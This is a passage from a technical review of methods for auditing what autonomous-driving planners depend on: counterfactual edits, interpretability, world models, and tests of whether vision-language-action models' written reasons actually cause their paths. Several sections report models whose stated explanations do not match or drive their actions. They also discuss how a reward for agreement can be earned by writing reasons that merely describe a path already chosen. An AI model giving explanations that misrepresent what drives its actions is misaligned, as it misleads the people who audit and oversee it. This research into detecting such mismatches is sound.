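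Roelofs and colleagues described the same problem in 2022, using the example of two pedestrians in a car's path, and used it to argue for human labels. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) instead start from an empty road, add one object, and measure how much the plan changes. At the T-junction, either car alone makes the planner wait, so both count as relevant.

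They applied this to Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate planning modules, in 10,000 simulated scenarios at one junction. In one scenario, adding a car that was about to turn across Autoware's path moved the plan by an average of 6.1 metres over five seconds. A car that stopped to give way moved it by 0 metres, although human annotators had labelled such cars as important in an earlier dataset.

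An audit that starts from an empty road misses the opposite kind of case. One scene in Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's attention study has two slow cars side by side, blocking both lanes. The table compares this scene with the junction. The plans for the two-lane road with one car or none are those a sensible planner would make.

| Cars present | Plan at the T-junction | Plan on the two-lane road |
|---|---|---|
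| Both | Wait | Slow down |
| Only the first (in the planner's lane) | Wait | Change lanes |
| Only the second (in the other lane) | Wait | Carry on |
| Neither | Turn | Carry on |

On the two-lane road, removing cars works because taking away either one frees a lane. Adding cars to an empty road does not work, because the car in the other lane has an effect only when the first car is also there. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave this kind of mutual influence to future work.

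Running the planner on all four combinations of two objects, each present or absent, would resolve both cases, but n objects have 2ⁿ combinations. A compromise is to remove objects in pairs as well as singly. For the 50 objects that SparseDrive's planning stage uses, this adds 1,225 runs per frame, and it would still miss cases where three cars each block the same turn. An empty road may also be unlike anything in a learned planner's training data, the problem Roelofs and colleagues raised about their own deletions.

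CADET and CVAA both remove one object at a time, so both can underestimate real causes. Panda and colleagues give the example of a car that faces two red lights and a person on the crossing. Each is a good reason to stop, and removing any one leaves the other two.

### Using edited images to look inside a planner

Edited images can also show which internal signals respond to a change. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that uses one front camera, the car's past motion and a route command. It gathers all of this into a single vector of 384 numbers before proposing paths. Individual numbers in such a vector tend to mix several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector as a short list of active features:

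z = ReLU( TopK( W · x , 24 ) )

Here x is the vector after rescaling and W is a learned matrix. TopK keeps the 24 largest of the 384 results, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original vector from the remaining values, which encourages each feature to stand for something more specific.

The next step was to edit the camera image while keeping past motion and route fixed. A language model found a suitable edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes. In 193 of these the edit was to turn a green light red, and in 145 it was to add a pedestrian. In one example, turning the light red sharply changed a few features and switched the plan from driving on to stopping. This is a cleaner test of traffic lights than CVAA's comparison, because only the colour differs between the two images.

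A feature that responds to a red light doesn't necessarily cause the braking. To check, Gagvani and colleagues increased individual features by hand and measured how hard the planner braked. Across the edits that should make a car stop, the direction of the braking change matched the feature's response to the edit 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the braking change and the feature's response was only 0.172. For most features, the response to an image is therefore a poor guide to the effect on braking, though some did much better, and one increased braking in every scene where they tested it.

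They also measured how much the planner's internal features depend on each input by running 9,000 images with three routes and two past motions, stopped and steadily moving. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from route and past motion alone, so much of the planner's internal state is independent of the camera. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, since left and right turns call for very different plans.

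Some edits went wrong. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Gagvani and colleagues also list as a failure an edit that added a clearly visible stop sign but barely shortened the planned path. If that edit was sound, the planner may have a fault of the kind an audit should find.

Panda and colleagues also traced their edits through Alpamayo, measuring how much each removal changed the signal that the language model passes to the part that draws the path. They split the removals at the median change in this signal and, separately, at the median change in the accuracy of the best path. About 17% of removals were below the median for the signal but above it for accuracy. If the two changes were unrelated, the figure would be 25%, so the signal carries some of the effect. But an audit that monitored only this signal would miss many removals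 that affect the path.

### Generating what would have happened

Still images can't show what happens after a planner reacts. If the planner brakes because of an edit to the image, the next camera frame has to come from a position the real car never occupied. Driving world models might supply that frame, since they generate future camera video from past frames and a chosen action.

Existing methods can already stage difficult scenes. *CounterScene* (2026) turns a recorded merge in which another vehicle gave way into one where that vehicle cuts in and forces an emergency stop. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) replaces the vehicle ahead with a different-looking one while keeping the scene's layout and motion. Planning was substantially worse than on generated video without the replacement, so poor video quality in general is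 unlikely to be the whole explanation. But video generators still don't reliably make the changes requested. In *TrafficImag*, the best one succeeded 55.0% of the time on 20 scenarios.

A staged scene only has to be plausible. It is harder to reconstruct what would have happened in one particular recording, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, explain. Suppose a car pulled out of a side street a moment after the driver chose to hold speed, and a tester asks what the camera would have shown if the driver had accelerated. World models usually generate from

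P( video | history, new action )

But the car hadn't yet appeared in the history, so the model has no reason to include it. The question requires

P( video under new action | history, what actually followed )

No real recording shows what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, because each moment happens only once. For the same reason, *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in VLAs, has to construct its reference paths for altered scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed 186 cases in CARLA with the driver acting differently. They scored each generated video on a scale from 0 (matching a replay where the event never happens) to 1 (matching the true replay). Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

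Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing evidence. Their method estimates the depth of each pixel in the real video, calculates where that pixel would appear from the new camera position, and uses the world model to fill the gaps. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Nearly all of the gain came from moving the pixels, which alone reached 0.65 to 0.68, while the world models mainly made the picture cleaner.

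The method covers only one second of video and assumes that other road users behave as they did in the recording, though over a longer period they would react. For example, if a pedestrian walked on while the real car kept its speed, the pedestrian also walks on in a generated video where the car slows down, even if a real one would have stopped on seeing it slow.

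## Testing whether a planner's stated reasons cause its actions

Editing scenes takes a lot of work. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) that write a reason before they output a path seem to offer an easier way to find out what a plan depends on. If a VLA writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, an auditor could take the pedestrian to be the cause. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Barez and colleagues in which 63% of recent papers on autonomous systems treat written reasoning as a way to interpret the model.

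The text is only one of two routes from the scene to the path.

```
    camera images, own motion, route
         /                   \
        v                     v
  written reason  -------->  path
```

A written reason counts as causal evidence only if it depends on what is really in the scene and the path depends on what the reason means. The second dependence, shown by the arrow on the right, is the difficult one to establish. A VLA can draw its path directly from the images and its own motion, and write a plausible reason from the same inputs. The reason and the path will then agree because they share a cause, much as the brake light and the braking did. Testing whether the text has any influence on the path requires replacing the text and keeping everything else the same.

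### Rewriting the reason

Manalu and colleagues did this with four finished VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The text reaches the path differently in each design:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its waypoints as one continuous sequence, so the reasoning is part of the input for each waypoint.
- ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene. It condenses the result into a planning vector, from which another module generates the path.
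- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from NVIDIA, write a single sentence with a decision and its cause. A second network draws the path using the language model's internal record of both the sentence and the images. (Alpamayo-R1 is the model that Panda and colleagues tested under the name Alpamayo 1.)

The test runs a model normally, edits the text it wrote, then has the model generate a new path from the edited text, using the same images and random seed. There are five edits. "Delete" removes the text, and "filler" replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length. "Swap" inserts a decision from another scene. "Falsify" has a language model rewrite the decision, for example changing a nudge to the right into a nudge to the left. "Negate" uses a fixed template, such as a statement that there is no need to stop.

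A path might also shift just because the wording is different. Manalu and colleagues therefore paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = D( path after edit, original path ) − D( path after paraphrase, original path )

D is the average distance in metres between two paths. For scale, the study also measured how far the path moves when the cameras go blank. If a falsified reason moves the path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 and blank cameras move it by 3, the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 metres, or 20% of the effect of blanking.

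The table gives the average effects in metres. DriveLM here means 799 scenes based on nuScenes, and PhysicalAI-AV means 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Falsify | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
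| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of normal text than to its meaning. A falsified reason moves ORION's path no further than a harmless paraphrase does. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning move the path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the text does. Alpamayo-R1 responds to falsified decisions but hardly to swapped or negated ones, which would be odd for a model that acts on the meaning of its text.

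The 0.005 for Alpamayo-1.5 means that deleting its reason moves the path about as little as rephrasing it. A wrong reason can change the path, but the model can plan much the same path with no reason at all, perhaps because its own reasons mostly repeat what the second network already gets from the images.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, partly because even the largest effect of a change in meaning is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But this comparison ignores how far each edit should move the path. If a model follows its text perfectly and an edit changes a half-metre nudge to the left into a half-metre nudge to the right, the path moves by at most 1 metre, which is 30% of the 3.28 metres for blank cameras. An edit that changes "stop" to "carry on" could move the end of the path by tens of metres. The averages mix both kinds of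 edit, so 19% could mean that the model follows small changes closely or that it responds weakly to large ones. It would be better to compare each shift with the shift expected from a model that follows its text perfectly.

D also measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, measured direction by replacing the text while the models drove along an empty road in CARLA. Inserting a reason about a pedestrian cut the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres. A reason about a car cut it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate added 0.08 metres. When they inserted the reason about a car at every step, these small changes accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal.

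ORION's text also affected its path, but not because of what the text meant. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run.

| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter plan | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text written while braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

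The word "depicts" appears in all of ORION's texts on that route and has nothing to do with braking. This is strong evidence that ORION's stated reasons don't explain its actions, even though replacing those reasons changes what it does.

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 need more caution because simulated images look different from the real ones it was trained on, which probably weakens its vision and makes it depend more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat its effect sizes as upper bounds. When they placed an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear, the influence of the text depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

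### Checking the path against the stated direction

Manalu and colleagues also looked at unedited outputs. For every scene in which a model's stated reason committed it to the left or the right, they checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and data | Stated direction followed | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
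| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

On this test, AutoVLA's actions appear to follow its stated reasons, while the Alpamayo models do no better than chance. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the edits.

AutoVLA's high score may come from a confounder, the driving instruction it receives as input. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without either influencing the other. ORION shows the same combination in CARLA. As it approached a crossing pedestrian, its text and speed agreed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo-1.5, but shuffling ORION's words made no difference.

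The Alpamayo models may score low because of how the test measures direction. The examples Manalu and colleagues show are nudges, such as moving right to pass a stopped truck. NVIDIA's labelling rules define a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, so a car that performs one correctly may be back in the middle of the lane by the end of the path.

Bends in the road cause a further problem. After a distance s on a bend of radius R, a car that simply follows its lane has moved sideways, relative to its starting direction, by about

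s² / (2R)

At 36 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in six seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up about 60² / 2,000 = 1.8 metres to one side of its original heading. If the road bends right and the car nudges half a metre to the left, its endpoint is still 1.3 metres to the right. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for the road's curvature, so they would count the nudge as a contradiction.

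If most of the stated directions were nudges, and bends went left and right equally often, a model that always carried out its stated direction would score around 50% on this test, as would a model whose text had no effect on its path. The near-zero gap for Alpamayo-1.5 suggests that the car seldom stays on the stated side, though it may still move there briefly. Measuring the car's largest offset from the middle of its lane would be more informative. Another option is to compare the paths that follow from "left" and "right" in the same scene, which cancels out the effect of the bend. The falsified reasons already provide some such pairs.

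Agreement also depends on how much of the stated reasoning has to match the path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. It compared four steering and acceleration actions extracted from each text with the path. All four matched in 50% of scenarios for the best model, 29% for AutoVLA and 16% for Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's 93% agreement covers only the side on which its path ends, and was measured mostly in more ordinary traffic.

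Wagner and colleagues then had a simple vehicle model carry out the stated actions. For eight of the ten models, this produced better plans than the models' own paths. For Alpamayo-1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2, the models' own paths were better. A mismatch between text and path in these two models may do little harm to their driving, but it makes their text less useful as an explanation.

### Removing the object that the reason names

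The edits to the text test whether the stated reason affects the planned path. To test whether the reason depends on the scene, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, then let the model write a new text and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, erasing each object from every camera view that showed it. They chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, so that these would not reveal the object.

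None of the new texts treated the missing object as still present. This shows that the objects in the text come from the images, but not that the named object was the one that mattered for the path.

The new paths did not always fit the new reasons. In one scene, erasing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the reasons caused the paths, since the edited image can change the text and the path separately.

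### Retraining with and without reasons

Another way to test whether reasons matter is to train one planner to write them and another to output only a path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did this with several versions of the same model. They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. In the table, "motion and route" means the car's current motion, its past path and the navigation command, which the model receives as text. The scores cover the first three seconds of each plan.

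| Trained to output | Input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and path | Images, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Path only | Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Path only | Motion and route | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reason and path | Images | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, makes no real difference, but removing the motion and route data lowers both scores sharply. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning these models learn to write is a by-product of training and does not carry information from the scene to the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

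The comparison shows convincingly that this model didn't need written reasons to do well on this benchmark. As Manalu and colleagues point out, it can't show that a model that does write reasons ignores them. One planner could base its path on its text while another found an equally good path directly from past motion, and both would score the same. The third row also suggests that the benchmark is too easy to settle the question. A planner without cameras scores 92.54, which leaves little room for reasoning about the scene to help.

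In NVIDIA's own retraining comparison, by contrast, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 trained with reasons had a lower error on difficult scenes than one trained on paths alone (0.868 metres versus 0.994 over six seconds, counting only the best of six proposed paths). But this doesn't show that the text affects the path either, because learning to write reasons could have improved the network's internal representation of the scene, and therefore its paths, even if the paths don't depend on the text.

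Replacing the text in a trained model tests whether that model's path depends on what its stated reason means, which retraining doesn't establish. The test can't show whether training on reasons was worthwhile. The replacement text also usually conflicts with the images, so the model's response may not reflect how it uses text that fits the scene.

Wagner and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 under conditions closer to normal use by hiding the text from the part of the model that produces the path. The average L2 error fell from 3.30 to 2.95 metres. The model evidently doesn't need its text to plan well, but average errors can mask changes in individual paths, as they did when Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users.

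Song and colleagues also ran an audit that supports their hypothesis more directly. They left the images alone and mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, one of their reasoning models still wrote a correct argument for going left but planned a path to the right, which shows that past motion overrode the stated reason in that model.

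### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

If imitation leaves a planner's stated reasons and paths loosely connected, training could reward agreement between them, as NVIDIA's recipe for Alpamayo-R1 does. A program converts the planned path into basic actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the intended actions described in the model's text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the text.

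NVIDIA tried the reward on a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Another model graded the reasons from 0 to 5.

| Training | Agreement | Grade of reasons | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasons | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasons and agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m |

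Rewarding only good reasons improved the text but made it agree less with the path. Judging a VLA by how sensible its explanations sound can therefore be misleading. Adding the second reward fixed the agreement and reduced the path error.

However, a model can earn this reward in two ways. It can change its path to follow its stated reason, or it can learn to write reasons that describe the path it was going to take anyway. The reason causes the path only in the first case, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. A reward could distinguish between them if training sometimes replaced the stated reason and checked whether the path changed to match.

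Comparing the released models gives a rough test of what reinforcement learning achieves, because Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it and the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. Swapping the decision had an effect of 0.070 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.475 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, while negating it had effects of 0.101 and 0.600 metres, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning.

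Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this last stage of training. But according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), Alpamayo-1.5 also has a new underlying language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and Nguyen and colleagues add that Alpamayo-1.5 learned from more data. Any of these changes could have made it more responsive to text. To isolate the effect of the reward, NVIDIA would have to release versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning.

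Song and colleagues also trained their reasoning model with reinforcement learning, and its closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 91.74. They take this as evidence that such training can't repair the disconnect between the model's stated reasons and its actions. But their rewards covered only position, speed and output format, so the result is little evidence about whether rewarding agreement between reasons and actions would work.

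### Changing instructions, images and scene descriptions

Some driving models also take text instructions from a passenger or a navigation system. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) reworded these instructions and had two models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, drive the same CARLA routes again. The driving scores are for the benchmark's short routes.

| Instruction | LMDrive | BEVDriver |
|---|---|---|
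| Original | 70.40 | 70.20 |
| Paraphrased | 55.46 | 61.22 |
| Ambiguous | 55.22 | 60.44 |
| With typing errors and similar noise | 56.03 | 69.67 |
| Misleading | 36.76 | 37.70 |

The misleading instructions were to ignore the navigation and turn the other way, so the low scores in the last row partly reflect the model following them. The results with paraphrases are more worrying, because the requested manoeuvre is the same. But on the full set of longer routes, LMDrive's score rose from 35.63 to 40.75 with paraphrases and to 45.07 with typing errors. Typing errors are unlikely to make instructions clearer, so part of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

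Degrading the camera images can reveal a link between reasons and paths without editing the reasons themselves. In 1,996 scenarios with added noise, fog or extreme lighting, Alpamayo-R1's path moved by 21.8 metres on average when its written reason changed, and by 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. A changed reason could therefore serve as a warning that the path has become unreliable. This link isn't evidence that the reason moved the path, because the degraded image is an input to both.

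DRIV-EX avoids stated reasons altogether and looks for the smallest change to a planner's input that flips its decision. Cardiel and colleagues tested it on LC-LLM, a language model that reads a written description of motorway traffic and plans the car's next manoeuvre. The search minimises

loss = −log P( target decision | description )

Words can't change gradually, so DRIV-EX adjusts the vectors that represent them. Converting the adjusted vectors directly back into words tends to produce gibberish, so DRIV-EX has a language model rewrite the description word by word, while steering it towards both the adjusted vectors and the original wording. It then keeps the rewrite closest to the original among those that change the planner's decision.

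Slightly changing the position or speed of a nearby vehicle can turn a safe plan into a dangerous one. Some changes in the planner's decision are expected, because any planner must stop changing lanes below some gap size. A change is a fault if the new decision is unsafe in the altered scene, or if the altered detail should not have mattered.

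## Can driving data alone separate causes from correlates?

Calling a planner's dependence on some factor a shortcut requires knowing that the factor shouldn't affect its decisions. CausalVAD tries to learn this from driving data by estimating the contexts behind the recorded scenes. Guo and colleagues argue that data can't show this when a shortcut holds everywhere in it, so CADET relies on physics. This is the most basic difference between the two methods, and a larger network or more recordings of the same kind wouldn't resolve it.

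### A correlate that is always there

In the mailbox example, drivers brake more on residential streets, which also have more mailboxes. Suppose the recordings come from three cities and nobody logged the type of road. In each city, the expert brakes in 42% of the moments with a mailbox and 18% of those without.

Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The type of road may cause both the mailboxes and the braking, in which case removing the mailboxes wouldn't change the braking. Or drivers may brake for mailboxes, in which case removing them would cut braking from 42% to 18%. Because both explanations predict the same recordings, neither a low training loss nor data from a fourth, similar city would show which is right.

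Data from a city where mailboxes are equally common on both types of road would show which is the cause. If it is the type of road, the expert will brake 30% of the time with or without a mailbox. If it is the mailboxes, the expert will still brake 42% of the time with a mailbox and 18% without one.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Invariance methods look for such differences between environments, which may be cities, weather conditions or times of day. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so a classifier should discard it. Mixing the two countries' photographs hides this variation.

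Another of their examples has the same structure as the brake light. A cause X₁ produces Y, which produces X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ could be a hazard, Y the braking and X₂ the brake light. The table gives the weights that best predict Y in two environments, calculated from their formulas.

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
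|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Ordinary training uses both inputs but relies almost entirely on X₂, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. Only the rule based on X₁ alone is the same in both environments, which identifies X₁ as the cause. But if σ² were 10 in both environments, every rule would be the same in both, and the data would give no reason to reject X₂.

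Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training loss. For each environment e, it adds a penalty if scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the error there:

loss = Σₑ [ errorₑ + λ · (slope of errorₑ as the output is rescaled)² ]

An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a set of variables that predicts the target with the same error distribution in every environment. It needs meaningful variables instead of pixels, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that the search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

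*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in its linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. Three environments, such as sun, rain and night, would therefore be enough for at most two such dimensions. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so recording more hours in the same conditions doesn't help. For non-linear models, the paper proves that a predictor can come close to satisfying IRM in training and still rely on shortcuts in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

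Invariant causal prediction also assumes that the rule connecting causes to actions is the same in every environment. Driving data can easily violate this assumption. Experts leave more room in the rain, so a real cause such as a vehicle cutting in affects their actions differently in wet and dry weather.

Both problems appeared when Guo and colleagues tried a simple invariance test on SpurGen, their synthetic benchmark. The test checked whether each object class's average influence on the artificial planner differed between sun, rain and night and, if so, flagged the high-influence objects in that class. Precision was 0.11 and recall was 0.20.

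The recall is consistent with the test catching all 51 billboard shortcuts, which hold only in the sun, and missing all 204 mailbox shortcuts, which hold in any weather. Most flags were false alarms because the planner is reasonably more careful at night and in the rain, and the test flags that variation too. This test is much cruder than IRM or invariant causal prediction, so its scores don't measure how well those methods would do, but they would also fail on a shortcut that holds in every environment.

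### Learned substitutes for a missing context

CausalVAD tries to reconstruct the unrecorded "type of road" variable by clustering a trained planner's queries, rather than by comparing environments. Vision researchers use such substitutes because, as *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021) concedes, nobody can control for every confounder if the confounders are unobserved.

Statisticians have debated a similar idea since *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) introduced the deconfounder. This method fits a model in which a few hidden factors explain why many possible causes, recorded together, tend to co-occur. It then adjusts for those factors as if they had been measured. In an example from *Multiple Causes* (2019), a person's lifestyle affects both their diet and their body fat, and the combination of foods they eat gives clues about their lifestyle.

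D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that this can't identify causal effects in general without further assumptions about how the outcome arises. The mailbox figures show why. Suppose clustering correctly finds that 80% of the moments with a mailbox are on residential streets, but can't tell which moments those are. The expert brakes in 42% of the moments with a mailbox, but these could include all of the main-road moments or none of them. Trying both extremes in the backdoor formula gives

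0.26 ≤ P(brake | do(mailbox)) ≤ 0.64

0.11 ≤ P(brake | do(no mailbox)) ≤ 0.45

The true value is 0.30 in both cases, but the data are also consistent with mailboxes causing braking or preventing it.

Now suppose each scene reveals its context with certainty. The backdoor formula needs examples of the same scene in different contexts, and there are none. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, express the difficulty in another way. If a function g computes the context from the scene, then

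P(y | s, g(s)) = P(y | s)

The substitute adds no information once the scene is known, so adjusting for it adds no information about the effect. This applies to CausalVAD because it computes its prototype weights from the current query.

Detailed camera images may make it harder to separate causes from correlates. *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) proves that, with suitable extra variables, a hidden context becomes easier to recover as the contexts overlap less. But less overlap also leaves fewer comparable scenes for the adjustment. For this reason, Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) recommend simple substitutes in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*. They conclude that having many causes helps but does "not remove the need for structure".

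Grimmer and colleagues also reanalysed the deconfounder's main case study, which estimates how actors affect film revenue. The method estimated that brief cameos by the comic-book writer Stan Lee added $15.5 billion in revenue. Ordinary regression gave similarly implausible results, but adjusting for each film's budget gave much more reasonable ones. The equivalent for driving would be to record the context directly. A map can supply the type of road, and wiper settings can indicate rain. D'Amour also recommends using such indicators, known as proxy variables.

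In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei say that the deconfounder was never a black-box solution. Their theorems require a model that fits the causes and determines the substitute confounder precisely, which they say happens as the number of causes goes to infinity. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) adds that the proposed counterexamples violate the theory's assumptions. So the theorems may well be correct and still be of little use for driving if driving data don't meet their conditions.

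In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, one of the critical papers, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) describe a case close to CausalVAD. They accept that a learned substitute can work when the confounder is membership of a cluster that affects all the causes and the outcome, such as ancestry in genetics. The relevant theorem also requires each cause to have the same effect in every cluster, and CausalVAD's additive assumption plays the same role.

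### Does context simply add on?

CausalVAD treats a score inside the network as a(s) + b(c), where a(s) depends on the scene and b(c) on the context. This sum can't represent an expert who, in rain, brakes harder when a vehicle cuts in but otherwise drives normally. If b(rain) is large enough to produce the extra braking for a cut-in, the planner also brakes in the rain when no vehicle is cutting in.

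Even if the assumption holds, the data don't determine how to divide the score. Ogburn and colleagues point out that when the context is computed from the causes, the direct effect must also be smoother than the context's effect. CausalVAD has no such restriction. For any function h,

a(s) + b(g(s)) = [ a(s) + h(g(s)) ] + [ b(g(s)) − h(g(s)) ]

Training can therefore move part of the context's contribution into the supposedly causal term without changing any prediction.

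CausalVAD's derivation also subtracts the average context term, Σ_c P(c) · b(c), although its adjusted prediction includes that term. The mailbox example shows what this subtraction does, with a(s) equal to 0 because mailboxes have no effect, and b(c) equal to 0.5 on residential streets and 0.1 on main roads.

| Calculation | Mailbox | No mailbox | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed braking rate | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
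| Backdoor adjustment | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Observed rate minus the average context term | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Observed rate minus the context term for that scene | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the average, as the equation specifies, lowers every score by 0.30 and leaves the shortcut intact. The similarity weights in CausalVAD's modules are closer to the last row. They remove the shortcut only if they match the true probability of each context given the scene, and training doesn't enforce this. The vision method in *Causality is all you need* (2023) uses the same softmax approximation but keeps the average context as an input, as the backdoor formula suggests.

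The softmax approximation is also limited to class probabilities. It could justify the perception module, but it doesn't apply to a plan, which is a list of positions. The interaction module changes queries several layers before the plan, and the approximation doesn't cover those layers either.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation isn't "a rigorous mathematical proof of causal identifiability". An effect is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions determine a single value for it. CausalVAD may still reduce shortcuts in practice, but showing this requires testing the finished planner.

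### Physics as outside knowledge

CADET's physics prior handles the mailbox correctly, but an object can be a good reason to slow down or stop without being on a collision course:

- A red light or stop sign stands beside or above the road and never moves into the car's path.
- An ambulance with its siren on may be coming up from behind in the next lane. Guo and colleagues give objects behind or to the side a prior near 0, and the formula has no term for sound.
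- A pedestrian waiting at a crossing has no overlap with the car's path and an infinite time to collision until they step out.
- A parked truck may hide a child. The child has no query because the detector can't see them, and the truck's prior is 0.

If a planner responds correctly to one of these objects, and that object has the largest influence in the scene, CADET gives it a score of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and flags it as spurious. The audit of SparseDrive couldn't make this mistake with lights or signs, because its detector doesn't cover them, but it could with trucks and pedestrians.

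The prior also depends on a trained detector. Guo and colleagues describe the prior as independent of the training distribution, which is true of its geometry, but the object's position, speed, class and confidence score all come from a network trained on driving data. If that network has learned to associate pedestrians with strollers, its confidence that an object is a pedestrian could partly reflect a nearby stroller.

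Confidence causes a more direct problem because it multiplies the whole prior. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian stands fully in the car's path, with an overlap of 1 and a class weight of 1, so the prior equals the detector's confidence. If the planner relies on this pedestrian more than on anything else, the influence is 1, and the scores without the stability term are as follows.

| Detection confidence | Prior | Score | Result |
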